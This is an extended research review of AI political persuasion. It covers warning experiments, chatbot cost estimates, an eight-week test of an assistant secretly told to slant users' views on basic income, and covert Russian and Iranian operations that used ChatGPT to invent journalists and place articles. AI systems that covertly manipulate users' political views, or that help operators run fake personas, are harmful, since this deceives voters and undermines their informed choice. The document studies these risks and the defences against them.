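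A fourth group read only that AI systems can be biased despite their makers' efforts and should not be the last word on disputed questions. That message had no detectable effect. People seem to have resisted the chatbot when they thought it might favor the other side, but not when they were told only that it might be wrong.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found an even larger effect from a short warning that did not mention a political party. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, chatbots argued about housing policy or one of 15 other political topics. Some participants first read that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side. This warning reduced opinion change by 48%. A more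 specific version, which also revealed the position the chatbot would argue for, did no better.

The warning did not significantly reduce participants' overall trust in AI, which fell by less than 1 point out of 100. So people can doubt a particular conversation and still trust AI in general. The two general warnings may have had such different results because only Orchinik and Rand mentioned an intention to persuade in theirs, although the experiments also differed in topic and model.

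These findings fit Mercier's view that people are alert to what a speaker has to gain. People are normally less wary of a chatbot because it does not seem to have anything to gain, but a short reminder makes them wary again. For a manipulator, giving people no reason for distrust may matter more than winning their trust.

Distrust did not stop the persuasion, however. Roughly half of the effect remained after Orchinik and Rand's warning, and nearly three-quarters remained after the accusation of party bias. These are the best available estimates of how much people discount a chatbot once they suspect it, and both fall far short of the total rejection that would make a trusted intermediary necessary. Still, all the participants had agreed to the conversation and had to finish it to complete the study, whereas a suspicious person outside an experiment can close the window.

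The results also suggest that opinion leaders could make AI less persuasive by warning people about it. DiGiuseppe and Robison point out that prominent politicians have begun to attack AI systems as biased. Donald Trump, for example, has called them "woke". A party leader whom millions of people trust could spread such a warning far more widely than a researcher can, and perhaps more convincingly. AI might be able to persuade people without the help of trusted figures, but less easily when those figures oppose it.

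### What people think of campaigns that use AI

A chatbot that changes minds may still hurt the campaign that uses it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to talk with them through either a human or a chatbot. The campaign's stated purpose was either to inform or to persuade.

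In both countries, people found being contacted by a chatbot less acceptable than being contacted by a human, by a little over half a point on a seven-point scale. They also rated the organisation behind the chatbot about half a point lower and were more inclined to avoid future campaigns. Using a chatbot increased people's feeling that someone was threatening their freedom to make up their own minds by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, whereas an open attempt to persuade increased it by 0.8 to 0.9.

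Participants disliked the chatbot, but in both countries they said they were as willing to talk with a chatbot as with a human. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively favourable to the chatbot, perhaps because disagreeing with a machine is less awkward. However, participants were reacting only to a description, and people often misjudge what they would do.

The damage to a sponsor's reputation could deter a political party or a charity that needs the public's goodwill. It would deter a covert operator less, since they have no public reputation to protect and would be unlikely to disclose that a chatbot was trying to persuade people.

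### The persuader nobody tested

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that all the persuaders in their 2026 study were strangers to the people they talked with. They add that much persuasion by text happens between people who know each other, and that AI may not have an advantage over someone the audience already trusts. The friend-to-friend texting experiment gives this possibility some support. Although world champion debaters are a demanding benchmark for skill, comparing AI with a close relative would be a better test of how much trust matters.

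The missing experiment would put an AI up against such a person. Researchers could recruit pairs of friends in which one has a firm view on a local question, such as the rail line, and the other does not share it. They would then assign the undecided friends at random to different text conversations:

| | Persuader writes the messages | AI writes the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Friend is the partner | An ordinary conversation between friends | The friend sends what the AI has written |
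| Stranger is the partner | Somebody else's friend makes the case | The AI makes the case openly as an AI |

Comparing the two human conversations would show what friendship adds when ordinary people choose the words. Comparing the friend's own messages with the open AI would show whether friendship can make up for knowing far fewer facts. The conversation in which a friend sends the AI's words would imitate recruitment. If it moved opinion much further than any of the others, manipulators would have good reason to recruit their targets' friends, even though the AI could persuade people on its own.

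Such an experiment would not have to be enormous. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is:

people needed in each group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ smallest difference worth detecting)²

If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a difference of 4 points would take about 625 people per group, or 2,500 in all. Making the conversations natural would be harder than recruiting that many people. Friends often know each other's opinions already, and a friend who suddenly sends 300 words of statistics would arouse suspicion. The researchers should also ask about opinions again some months later, leaving the friends free to return to the subject in the meantime.

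To test the influence of a known doctor, researchers could invite patients to discuss a vaccination their doctor recommends by text with that doctor, a doctor they have never met, or an AI, and then check whether they get vaccinated. Many practices would have to take part, or the result might depend on a few unusually persuasive doctors. Including an unfamiliar doctor would help show whether patients trust their own doctor because of medical training or because of years of good care.

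## Whether AI can get people to listen at scale on its own

Outside a paid experiment, a campaign has to find its own audience. The few measurements available suggest that most people ignore an invitation to talk with a chatbot. Many of these measurements come from Chen and colleagues, whose framework for judging persuasion risks appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026. The figures below are from the preprint.

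Their two experiments, with 10,417 participants, tested whether a chatbot persuades better than ordinary campaign material once it has people's attention. In the first, some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported lower college fees for undocumented immigrants. Others discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model made by Anthropic, which identified itself as an AI to half of them and posed as Nicole, a 34-year-old teacher from El Paso, to the rest. The video and the chatbot were about equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later. Posing as Nicole made no detectable difference.

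The second experiment used a newer model, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and three policies. The chatbot was about 3 percentage points ahead of the advertisement on the minimum wage, 4 points behind on which toilets transgender people may use, and roughly level on immigration. Overall, there was no difference in the share of people persuaded. Later models have done better than advertisements, as the 2026 experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le showed, but the costs are easier to compare when both methods persuade equally well. The comparison then depends on the price of getting people's attention and how much of the effect remains outside a survey.

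### The price of a conversation

Chen and colleagues bought advertisements from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that invited people to chat with an AI chatbot. The first campaign cost $199.74 and reached 14,523 accounts. It produced 650 clicks, but only 55 people, about one per 264 accounts reached, typed anything to the chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.63 in advertising and about 5 cents in computing.

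The second campaign offered a $1 gift card. Its advertisement reached 8,253 people, of whom 248 took part and 102 typed at least one message. The payment roughly tripled the share of people who typed anything. But 59% of participants typed nothing and saw only the chatbot's greeting, which contained no argument. Only 73 people, or 0.9% of those reached, typed at least two messages.

The cost of winning one person over is:

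cost per person won over = cost of one exposure ÷ share of people whom one exposure wins over

Five weeks after the first experiment, support for the tuition policy was about 5 percentage points higher both among people who had talked with the chatbot and among people who had watched the video. Chen and colleagues assumed that a conversation started by a Meta advertisement would have the same effect, so each person won over would cost $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or $74. (Their appendix puts the five-week effect on the tuition question nearer 7 points for both methods. That would lower both costs in the same proportion.)

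For video advertising, they used a price of $50 per 1,000 views, which campaign professionals reported paying on YouTube around the 2024 election. They assumed that only 1% of the effect would remain outside the survey, because they had told participants to watch carefully and people at home may not. One view would then persuade 0.05% of viewers, so the cost per person persuaded would be $100 ($0.05 ÷ 0.0005).

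The 1% came from a survey of 12 academics and campaign professionals, who had seen the survey result and estimated how much of it would remain in a real campaign one day after viewing. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues chose the lowest answer because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident. That caution is reasonable for advertisements, but they made no deduction at all for the chatbot. The table shows what happens to each cost as the surviving share changes:

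| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisement | Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $526 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $123 |
| 100% | $1 | $74 |

The published ranking compares the top figure for advertisements with the bottom figure for chatbots. With the experts' median for advertisements and no discount for the chatbot, the advertisement costs a tenth as much as the chatbot. Even a surviving share of 1.4% would make the advertisement cheaper.

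A chatbot conversation costs about 74 times as much as a video view, so it has to be about 74 times as effective per exposure to break even. Better models help only a little. On immigration, the chatbots in the later study by Chen, Kalla and Le persuaded about one and a half times as many people as the video did.

How far to discount the chatbot's effect is a matter of judgement. It probably deserves a smaller discount than the advertisement, because someone who has typed two replies has plainly paid attention, whereas a video can play with no one watching. Still, Chen and colleagues noticed from the transcripts that people who came through Meta engaged less than paid survey-takers. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, a news account of the research, adds that taking part in a scientific study may have made the AI seem more neutral than it would elsewhere. If the chatbot's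 effect were discounted by half, persuading each person would cost about $147.

Money is not the main obstacle to using chatbots this way. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the paid advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million real conversations and win over about 57,000 people. This would cost roughly $4.2 million at the prices they paid, which a well-funded national campaign could afford. But the same money would buy 84 million views of a video, which would win over 42,000 people if 1% of the effect survived and almost 600,000 if 14% did.

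Even 57,000 may be too high. Chen and colleagues note that a university ran the advertisements, and people are more likely to answer a survey from a university than one from another source. If the same holds for chatbots, trust also matters at the receive stage, because it affects whether a person starts the conversation.

Nearly all of the $3.68 went to finding someone to talk to. A company whose assistant people already use would pay only the 5 cents for computing. If its conversations were as persuasive as those in the survey, it could persuade one person for $1. The owner of a popular assistant therefore seems to be in a far better position than any campaign, provided it can persuade people during ordinary use.

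### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. This showed that a chatbot can push a political message on people who asked about something else, but the insertions were obvious. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a subtler version would work in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

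They built an assistant with web search, voice and image features, similar to commercial ones, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used another AI could import a file of their preferences. For four weeks, participants did paid tasks with the assistant, such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that they would become familiar with it. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

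The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. In the stealth group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The second group used the ordinary assistant. The third also used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey. All participants earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations.

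Basic income was a good subject for the slanted assistant because few Americans have firm views about it and it can come up naturally in a conversation about jobs, taxes or household budgets. The instructions allowed the assistant to mention basic income at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. A user who asked how to save for retirement might read that some people favour a guaranteed income, with a reason to like or dislike the idea.

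Even so, basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues then put an economic news story at the top of everyone's daily digest and added suggested conversation topics to the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had encountered it. Over the eight weeks, the assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

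At the end, the stealth group's views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the direction the assistant argued, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The low end of the margin of error was almost exactly zero. The single open conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the stealth effect was 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from no effect. The open conversation moved support by 21 points.

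### Splitting the tenfold gap

One explanation for the gap is that many people in the stealth group never received the message. Assignment to that group raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its side. Dividing 0.034 by that increase gives an effect of only 0.068 on those who did receive an argument. Failure to receive the message therefore explains a factor of two in the roughly tenfold gap, and everything else accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

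Other comparisons in the study help to narrow down the remaining factor of five:

| Situation | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the stealth group | 0.034 |
| Those who received an argument | 0.068 |
| The same, where a suitable opening had come up in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Covertly slanted chatbot, with people paid to discuss its subject | 0.17 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 |

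Brevity must account for some of it. The sentences naming basic income totaled 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in a typical open one. An aside also has to compete for the user's attention with whatever they wanted to know.

Fading probably explains another part of the difference. The researchers asked about opinions right after the open conversation, but a passing remark could have been weeks old. Among people who had given the assistant a chance to make such a remark within a day of the final survey, the corrected effect was twice as large. It fell to 0.087 when the researchers widened the window to a week. These people had chosen when to talk about money and work, so they may differ from the rest in other ways, and the researchers thought of this analysis only after seeing the data.

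Repetition didn't seem to make the assistant more persuasive. Velez and colleagues used people's conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the assistant the most openings. The top third went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect was no larger among people with more predicted openings. This counts against the view that a slanted assistant gradually persuades its users, though even the top third averaged fewer than two short mentions in eight weeks, which is little repetition.

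The effect of 0.17 comes from a shorter test during the familiarisation weeks, in which the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. Some participants got a version that secretly stressed the benefits of social media for mental health, and others got one that gave both sides. The slanted version shifted opinion, and an effect of about 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later but was no longer detectable by nine weeks. The assistant hid its purpose here too, so secrecy alone does not explain why the basic-income effect was so small. Unlike in the basic-income test, users here were already talking about the subject.

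A covert persuader therefore has to wait for an opening, and when one comes it can say very little without changing the subject. Better arguments would not solve either problem. An assistant has neither problem when its user asks directly about the disputed question.

The experiment also gives a reason to discount survey results for chatbots. In a pilot on Prolific, a paid survey site, a single open conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with one of the assistant's two models and 0.82 with the other. Among the registered voters in the main study, the effect was 0.36. The two samples differed in more than how they were recruited, but a drop of this size, more than a third, would raise Chen and colleagues' $74 figure to at least $115.

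### Suspicion, and the limits of the experiment

People in the stealth group were more inclined than those with the ordinary assistant to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and that it felt biased (by about 0.12). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the other participants did and used it about as often, so the only commercial damage so far was in what people said they would do.

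The open conversation was far more conspicuous than the stealth assistant. On the same questions, the gap between the open conversation and a chat about autumn was roughly ten times the gap for the stealth assistant. The open conversation was also about ten times as persuasive. People may still be persuaded when they can see that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, as in the experiments with warnings. But a company would have trouble using open persuasion, because users of an ordinary assistant have not agreed to sit through an argument about basic income and can go elsewhere.

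Velez and colleagues list some limits of their study that made persuasion easier than it would normally be and others that made it harder. It was easier because opinions on the subject move easily, the researchers paid people to keep talking, and they changed the home page to produce more openings. They would expect even less persuasion on abortion or a presidential race.

Other features of the study also limited the assistant's persuasiveness. Its instructions were deliberately restrained, and its makers had not trained it to be persuasive, though such training can matter a good deal. It did not steer users towards slanted sources. Participants had used it for only four weeks and knew that the study might expose them to persuasion. The effect was larger among participants who had trusted the assistant beforehand (0.060 standard deviations) than among the rest (0.021). This difference is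 what one would expect if AI replaces trusted people, but it could easily be due to chance.

A weak effect on a very large audience can still change more minds than a strong effect on a small one. If an assistant with 50 million adult users in a country won over one in every 100, it would persuade 500,000 people, almost nine times the 57,000 that Chen and colleagues expect from advertising a chatbot to 130 million. The estimate of one in 100 is very uncertain, and the true effect may be zero. But it is also about the effect that researchers find for a political advertisement, and campaigns evidently think advertisements are worth buying.

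### How often people raise elections themselves

If a slanted assistant does best when the user has chosen the subject, it matters how often users choose politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations that Americans had with its chatbot Claude in one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined to include doing research or trying to use a government service. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. Velez and colleagues found that 0.74% of conversations with their own assistant during the treatment period concerned the midterms, a share similar to the 0.51% on Claude.

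These figures are shares of conversations, and the share of people who have such conversations is bound to be higher. Someone who has ten conversations a week, 0.51% of them about elections, will discuss elections about once every 20 weeks. Users also differ widely from this average. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and such people are usually the hardest to persuade.

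September was also quiet compared with what followed. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of American conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, and about 10% touched on politics, a tenfold rise in six weeks. In 2024, election-related activity rose from less than 0.5% of all use to just over 1% in the weeks before the presidential election, according to company figures quoted in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*. The older figures cover business use of Claude as well as the consumer app, so the two years are not strictly comparable.

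Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of data released by Anthropic, reached the same conclusion. It also quotes a newspaper report of voters photographing their ballots and asking chatbots to help fill them in. But Anthropic found that users were much more likely to ask for help deciding in obscure contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures.

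Manipulation is most worrying in these obscure contests. The user has raised the subject, wants a full answer and may vote within hours, so the message can be long and its effect is unlikely to fade before the vote. Many voters also have no party leader or well-informed friend to tell them about a candidate for the county court. The experiment on basic income had none of these conditions, so its small effect is weak evidence about an assistant that slants its answers on the day people vote.

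### Bots that text first

Some campaigns now use chatbots to start conversations with voters. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that companies train to sound like a candidate and that can text thousands of voters separately at once. The bots also record what each voter cares about, which the campaign can use in later messages. Aaron Sheeks, who runs Akillion, an AI company with many political clients, told NPR that the aim was to give campaigns "a trained AI employee" that could answer questions about policing or taxes. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns were experimenting with AI texting mainly to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them.

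People in the political texting business disagree about whether AI will help. Some told NPR it would be revolutionary, while others regard political texts as a limited and annoying tool that AI will not improve. Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. A vendor's count of conversations would not settle the question, because the people who reply to a candidate's text may already be supporters.

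The calculation by Chen and colleagues shows that an independent test would have to measure both how many people reply and how much the conversations persuade them. In an invented example, if a text costs 3 cents and 2% of recipients reply, 100,000 texts get a campaign 2,000 conversations for about $3,100, including computing. If each conversation has the 5-point lasting effect found in the survey experiment, the campaign wins over 100 people at $31 each. If only 0.5% reply, it wins over 25 people at $121 each. A proper trial would randomly assign a list of phone numbers to the bot, an ordinary campaign text or no text, and later survey people from the whole list, including those who never answered.

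Response rates for related kinds of unrequested contact are not encouraging for the campaigns. Velez and colleagues emailed invitations to 4.97 million voters and enrolled 4,423, or about one in 1,100, even though they offered money. But they asked for months of participation, which is much more than a reply to a text, and many of the emails probably went unread. When Jungherr and Rauchfleisch described an approach by a campaign's chatbot, people said they would be about as willing to talk with it as with a human, but that may matter little if people ignore both.

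Text bots are also an imperfect example of AI acting alone. When a bot texts as a candidate, a voter who replies may be responding to a person they have known about for years. The bot replaces the volunteer who would otherwise have typed the answers, but it still relies on the candidate's reputation to get voters to open the text.

### What could widen the audience

Chen and colleagues expected the risk to grow as it became easier to bring people into contact with persuasive chatbots. The home page changes in the basic-income experiment show on a small scale how that might happen. In the two weeks before the changes, about 32 more people a week encountered the subject for the first time. At that rate, reaching the final figure would have taken another 11 weeks, but with the news story and suggested topics it took about three. Users could ignore both features, so a designer can multiply exposure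 without forcing anyone to discuss anything. However, the weekly surveys gave no evidence that opinions moved faster once exposure had risen.

Default placement could reach more people than advertising. Most people use the search engine and keyboard that came with their phone. If an assistant is built into the phone, the word processor and the search page, its maker can get conversations without paying $3.63 each to advertise for them. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, call AI's use in politics inevitable as language models replace search engines. A person who used to search for "rail line cost" and choose among ten links may now read a single answer, which gives whoever shapes that answer much more influence over what the person learns.

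An assistant could also start the conversation itself. It might notice that a polling day is near and offer to explain the ballot, or follow up a question about commuting with a remark about the rail line. Such helpful reminders would let a covert persuader raise a subject unprompted, whereas the assistant in the experiment had to wait for an opportunity. They would also be easier to detect, because an outsider can check whether an assistant raises the rail line with everyone who mentions a train, and a user who came for a timetable is likely to wonder why the assistant brought it up.

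The same technology could make people harder to reach. If an AI assistant sorts a voter's texts and emails, it may put a campaign bot's message in a folder the voter never opens. Campaigns would then have to get past the assistant before they could talk to the voter.

### A platform's permission

All these routes pass through a company that can refuse. Chen and colleagues needed Meta to accept their advertisements, a bulk texter needs phone networks to carry its messages, and anybody who wants to slant an assistant needs control of it or influence over the text it processes. These companies are intermediaries, but they do not act as opinion leaders. Meta sold the advertising space but did not recommend the chatbot or explain why users should believe it.

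A platform's permission is often much easier to obtain than a trusted person's support. A campaign that wants 200 pastors to speak against the rail line has to persuade them one at a time, and each has a congregation to answer to. An advertiser can reach the whole audience by paying the listed price. But a platform's refusal also has a larger effect. If a large company stops selling political advertisements or blocks a type of bot, it closes that route to every campaign at once, whereas a campaign can still ask the other 199 pastors if one refuses.

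Assistants give their owners even more control over what people receive. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that ChatGPT now shows American users registration deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with state and local election officials. This shows how quickly an owner can put a chosen supplier's material in front of users, who need not have heard of the supplier. In this case the material is a public service, and accurate polling locations are poorly suited to manipulating people.

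The large companies say they now use this power to keep political manipulation out. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company measures political bias in Claude and tries to prevent it. In its September sample, requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations. Anthropic produced this figure about its own product, and it covers misuse by users, not by the owner. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could guard against misuse by an owner by regularly asking an assistant the same questions and checking whether its answers have become more political. Such audits can work because covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, though a slant shown only to certain users would be harder to find.

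An operator who lacks permission can sometimes do without an AI company by downloading a capable model for free and running it privately. No company can switch off the resulting persuasive chatbot, but it comes with no users, so the operator still has to buy advertisements, send texts or find somebody whom people already listen to.

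## What covert influence campaigns gain from human voices

Covert campaigns have long had to choose between buying attention, building up fake accounts and getting help from people who already have an audience. Since about 2023, they have also known that AI can do the writing for almost nothing. If they still spend time and money on human voices, those voices probably provide something that AI-written text does not.

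This is only a rough inference. Investigators see only the campaigns they catch, and a bot that persuades people in private messages leaves much less evidence than a newspaper article. AI companies can read what operators type into their products, but they can't see what operators do with self-hosted models. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes its cases as the most notable and warns that they are not typical.

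Operators may also use people for reasons unrelated to persuasion. A team that has placed newspaper stories for ten years may keep doing what it knows. Other operators are contractors who have to satisfy a client. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian campaign that came back after an earlier ban and looked like the work of a marketing company. A contractor can show a client a newspaper cutting far more easily than a thousand private conversations, regardless of which changed more minds.

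### Campaigns built on fake accounts

The best-studied covert campaign took place before language models could write convincingly. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company financed by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans before the 2016 presidential election. Facebook told Congress that as many as 126 million people might have seen posts from the agency's pages over about two years, a total that includes anyone who scrolled past a single post.

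*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US Election* (2023), by Gregory Eady and colleagues, found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. The study linked repeated surveys of nearly 1,500 American Twitter users to the posts that could have appeared in each user's feed. 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure. Strong Republicans, most of whom needed little persuading to vote for Donald Trump, were exposed to about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats and independents were. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

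A survey of that size could miss a small effect. It also covers only Twitter and leaves out what happened when other people repeated the agency's material. Josephine Lukito and Chris Wells reported in the Columbia Journalism Review in 2018 that 32 of the 33 major American news outlets they examined had quoted tweets from the agency's accounts, usually as the opinions of ordinary citizens. The agency also recruited people. According to an American indictment from the same year, it paid one unwitting American to build a cage on a truck and another to stand in it dressed as Hillary Clinton in prison uniform. So even the standard example of a fake-account campaign used human help, and nobody has measured how much difference that help made.

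Investigators often grade campaigns by whether their messages escape the accounts that the operators control. Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI's investigations team, proposed the usual scale in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), published by the Brookings Institution:

| Category | How far the material has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading beyond the first community on each |
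| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside social media |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

Investigators can apply the scale without a survey, but it measures spread, not belief. It also favours campaigns that use human intermediaries, because a campaign reaches categories 4 and 5 only if journalists or prominent people pick up its material. A chatbot that privately changed a million minds might never leave category 1. If campaigns with human help get higher grades, part of the difference comes from how the scale defines its categories.

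### Buying commentators

In September 2024 American prosecutors charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, over nearly $10 million that allegedly went to a company in Tennessee. The indictment didn't name the company, but reporters soon identified it as Tenet Media, which published videos by well-known conservative commentators, including Tim Pool, Dave Rubin and Benny Johnson. According to the indictment, the company's founders knew the money was Russian, while the operators told two of the commentators that it came from a fictitious wealthy European banker. The commentators have described themselves as victims. The case has not gone to trial, so the prosecutors' allegations have not been tested in court.

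One commentator was promised $400,000 a month, plus a $100,000 signing bonus, for four videos a week. The company's videos had about 16 million views on YouTube by the time of the indictment, so RT spent roughly 60 cents a view. That is twelve times the 5 cents a view that Chen and colleagues used as the price of a political advertisement on YouTube. The figure slightly overstates the cost per view because the company also published on other platforms, but RT could still have bought far more views as advertising. As a foreign broadcaster, however, it would have had trouble buying political advertisements under its own name, and it evidently valued the commentators' standing with their audiences.

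RT got limited control for its money. Most of the videos were about American subjects such as immigration and inflation, on which the commentators already had firm opinions. The operators had to ask when they wanted something more specific. For example, after gunmen attacked a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, one of the accused asked for videos blaming Ukraine and the United States, and a founder reported that one commentator was happy to cover it. This fits Bennett and Manheim's suspicion that opinion leaders mostly reinforce what their followers think.

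RT was trying automation in the same period. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced it had disrupted a network of 968 X accounts that used AI to invent users and post as them. It said a deputy editor-in-chief at RT had organised the software's development. People connected with RT had AI personas and still allegedly spent millions on commentators. They may have thought the personas inadequate, or departments may simply have had different budgets.

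### Unwitting staff and invented journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two campaigns whose operators used ChatGPT. The company called the Russian one Dark Clark and the Iranian one Bogus Bylines.

The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that local people did research for the center in good faith, apparently without knowing who was behind it. Much of what it published seems to have been their original work. In *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, Lautman (2026) adds that the operators hired and paid these researchers through a fake persona, Mia Clark, and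 that OpenAI found more than 60 of the center's articles.

The operators paid researchers even though they had AI that could have written 60 articles in an afternoon. Human staff can interview experts, as these researchers did, and can answer sceptical callers who ask whether the center exists. But there is little sign that the center persuaded many people. The campaign's most visible success came from a hoax in Peru that did not depend on the researchers.

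In that hoax, the operators posed as a regional education authority and told schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet said a school had held such an event, a Polish outlet covered the affair, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. Everyone who passed the story on had a following or held office, and none of them needed to know where it had started. OpenAI rated the operation category 5, a rating it had never given a campaign before.

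The grade is based largely on the response of one far-right Polish politician, who may have needed little encouragement to denounce Bandera. The operators' own reports are also unreliable evidence of their success. OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, most of them supposedly American, and pitched their articles to small and medium-sized publications. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how an operator gave ChatGPT a draft and an outlet's submission guidelines, approved the suggested changes, then asked for a covering email to the editor. Some of the journalists had social media profiles and a professional biography, so an editor who searched for their names would find what looked like a career.

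One column, under the name Ervin B. Hoskins, ran in the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. Its publisher, David Adlerstein, had received it from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with material for years. He found the column thoughtful and did not check who Hoskins was. PeaceVoice did not know who Hoskins was either. The newspaper's readers trusted Adlerstein and he trusted PeaceVoice, so the operators had to deceive only PeaceVoice.

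Mina points out that the articles' arguments were not necessarily false. A column could criticize American policy fairly and still mislead readers about who was making the criticism. This counts as manipulation under the hidden-influence account, and a fact-checker who examined only the claims would miss it.

### The same operators' articles and comments

The Iranian campaign allows an unusually direct comparison, because its operators also used ChatGPT to produce batches of social media comments in English and Persian. They published the articles through editors and the comments through accounts they controlled. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives OpenAI's separate grades for the two. The table adds another Russian campaign from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), which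 promoted a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute:

| Campaign | Who passed the message on | Category | Recorded pick-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Schools, reporters and a politician | 5 | Stories in the Peruvian and Polish press and a politician's response |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Editors and a supplier of columns | 4 | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
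| Bogus Bylines, comments | Almost nobody | 2 | Few likes, views or replies |
| International Burke Institute | Few people outside the campaign | Low 3 | Few views for typical posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |

OpenAI reports that, among the 30 covert campaigns it has exposed in two and a half years, those that got into real media tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

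The outlets' size gives only a loose idea of how many people read the articles. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk. As a hypothetical example, if it shared an article and one follower in fifty saw the post, about 40,000 people would have seen at least the headline. If the article then persuaded 1% of them, the operators would have changed about 400 minds. OpenAI did not measure anyone's opinions, but comments that almost nobody reads could not change that many minds, however persuasive they were.

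The campaign placed nearly 100 articles in about fifteen months, or six or seven a month. ChatGPT could have drafted that many in a morning, so something other than drafting speed limited the campaign, most likely the number of editors willing to publish a freelance writer they had never met. Without a count of the rejected pitches, nobody can say how hard those editors were to fool.

Both campaigns relied on old methods. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists to send global media anti-US, Israel hoaxes* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared Iran's fake journalists to "Alice Donovan", a fictitious journalist from a 2017 Russian campaign. American websites published her articles, although some were copied from other writers. AI reduced the work and improved the English. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian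 operation like this would have struggled much more to write prose that real outlets accepted. The operators of the recent Russian campaign, by contrast, used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors.

### Borrowing a reputation without the person

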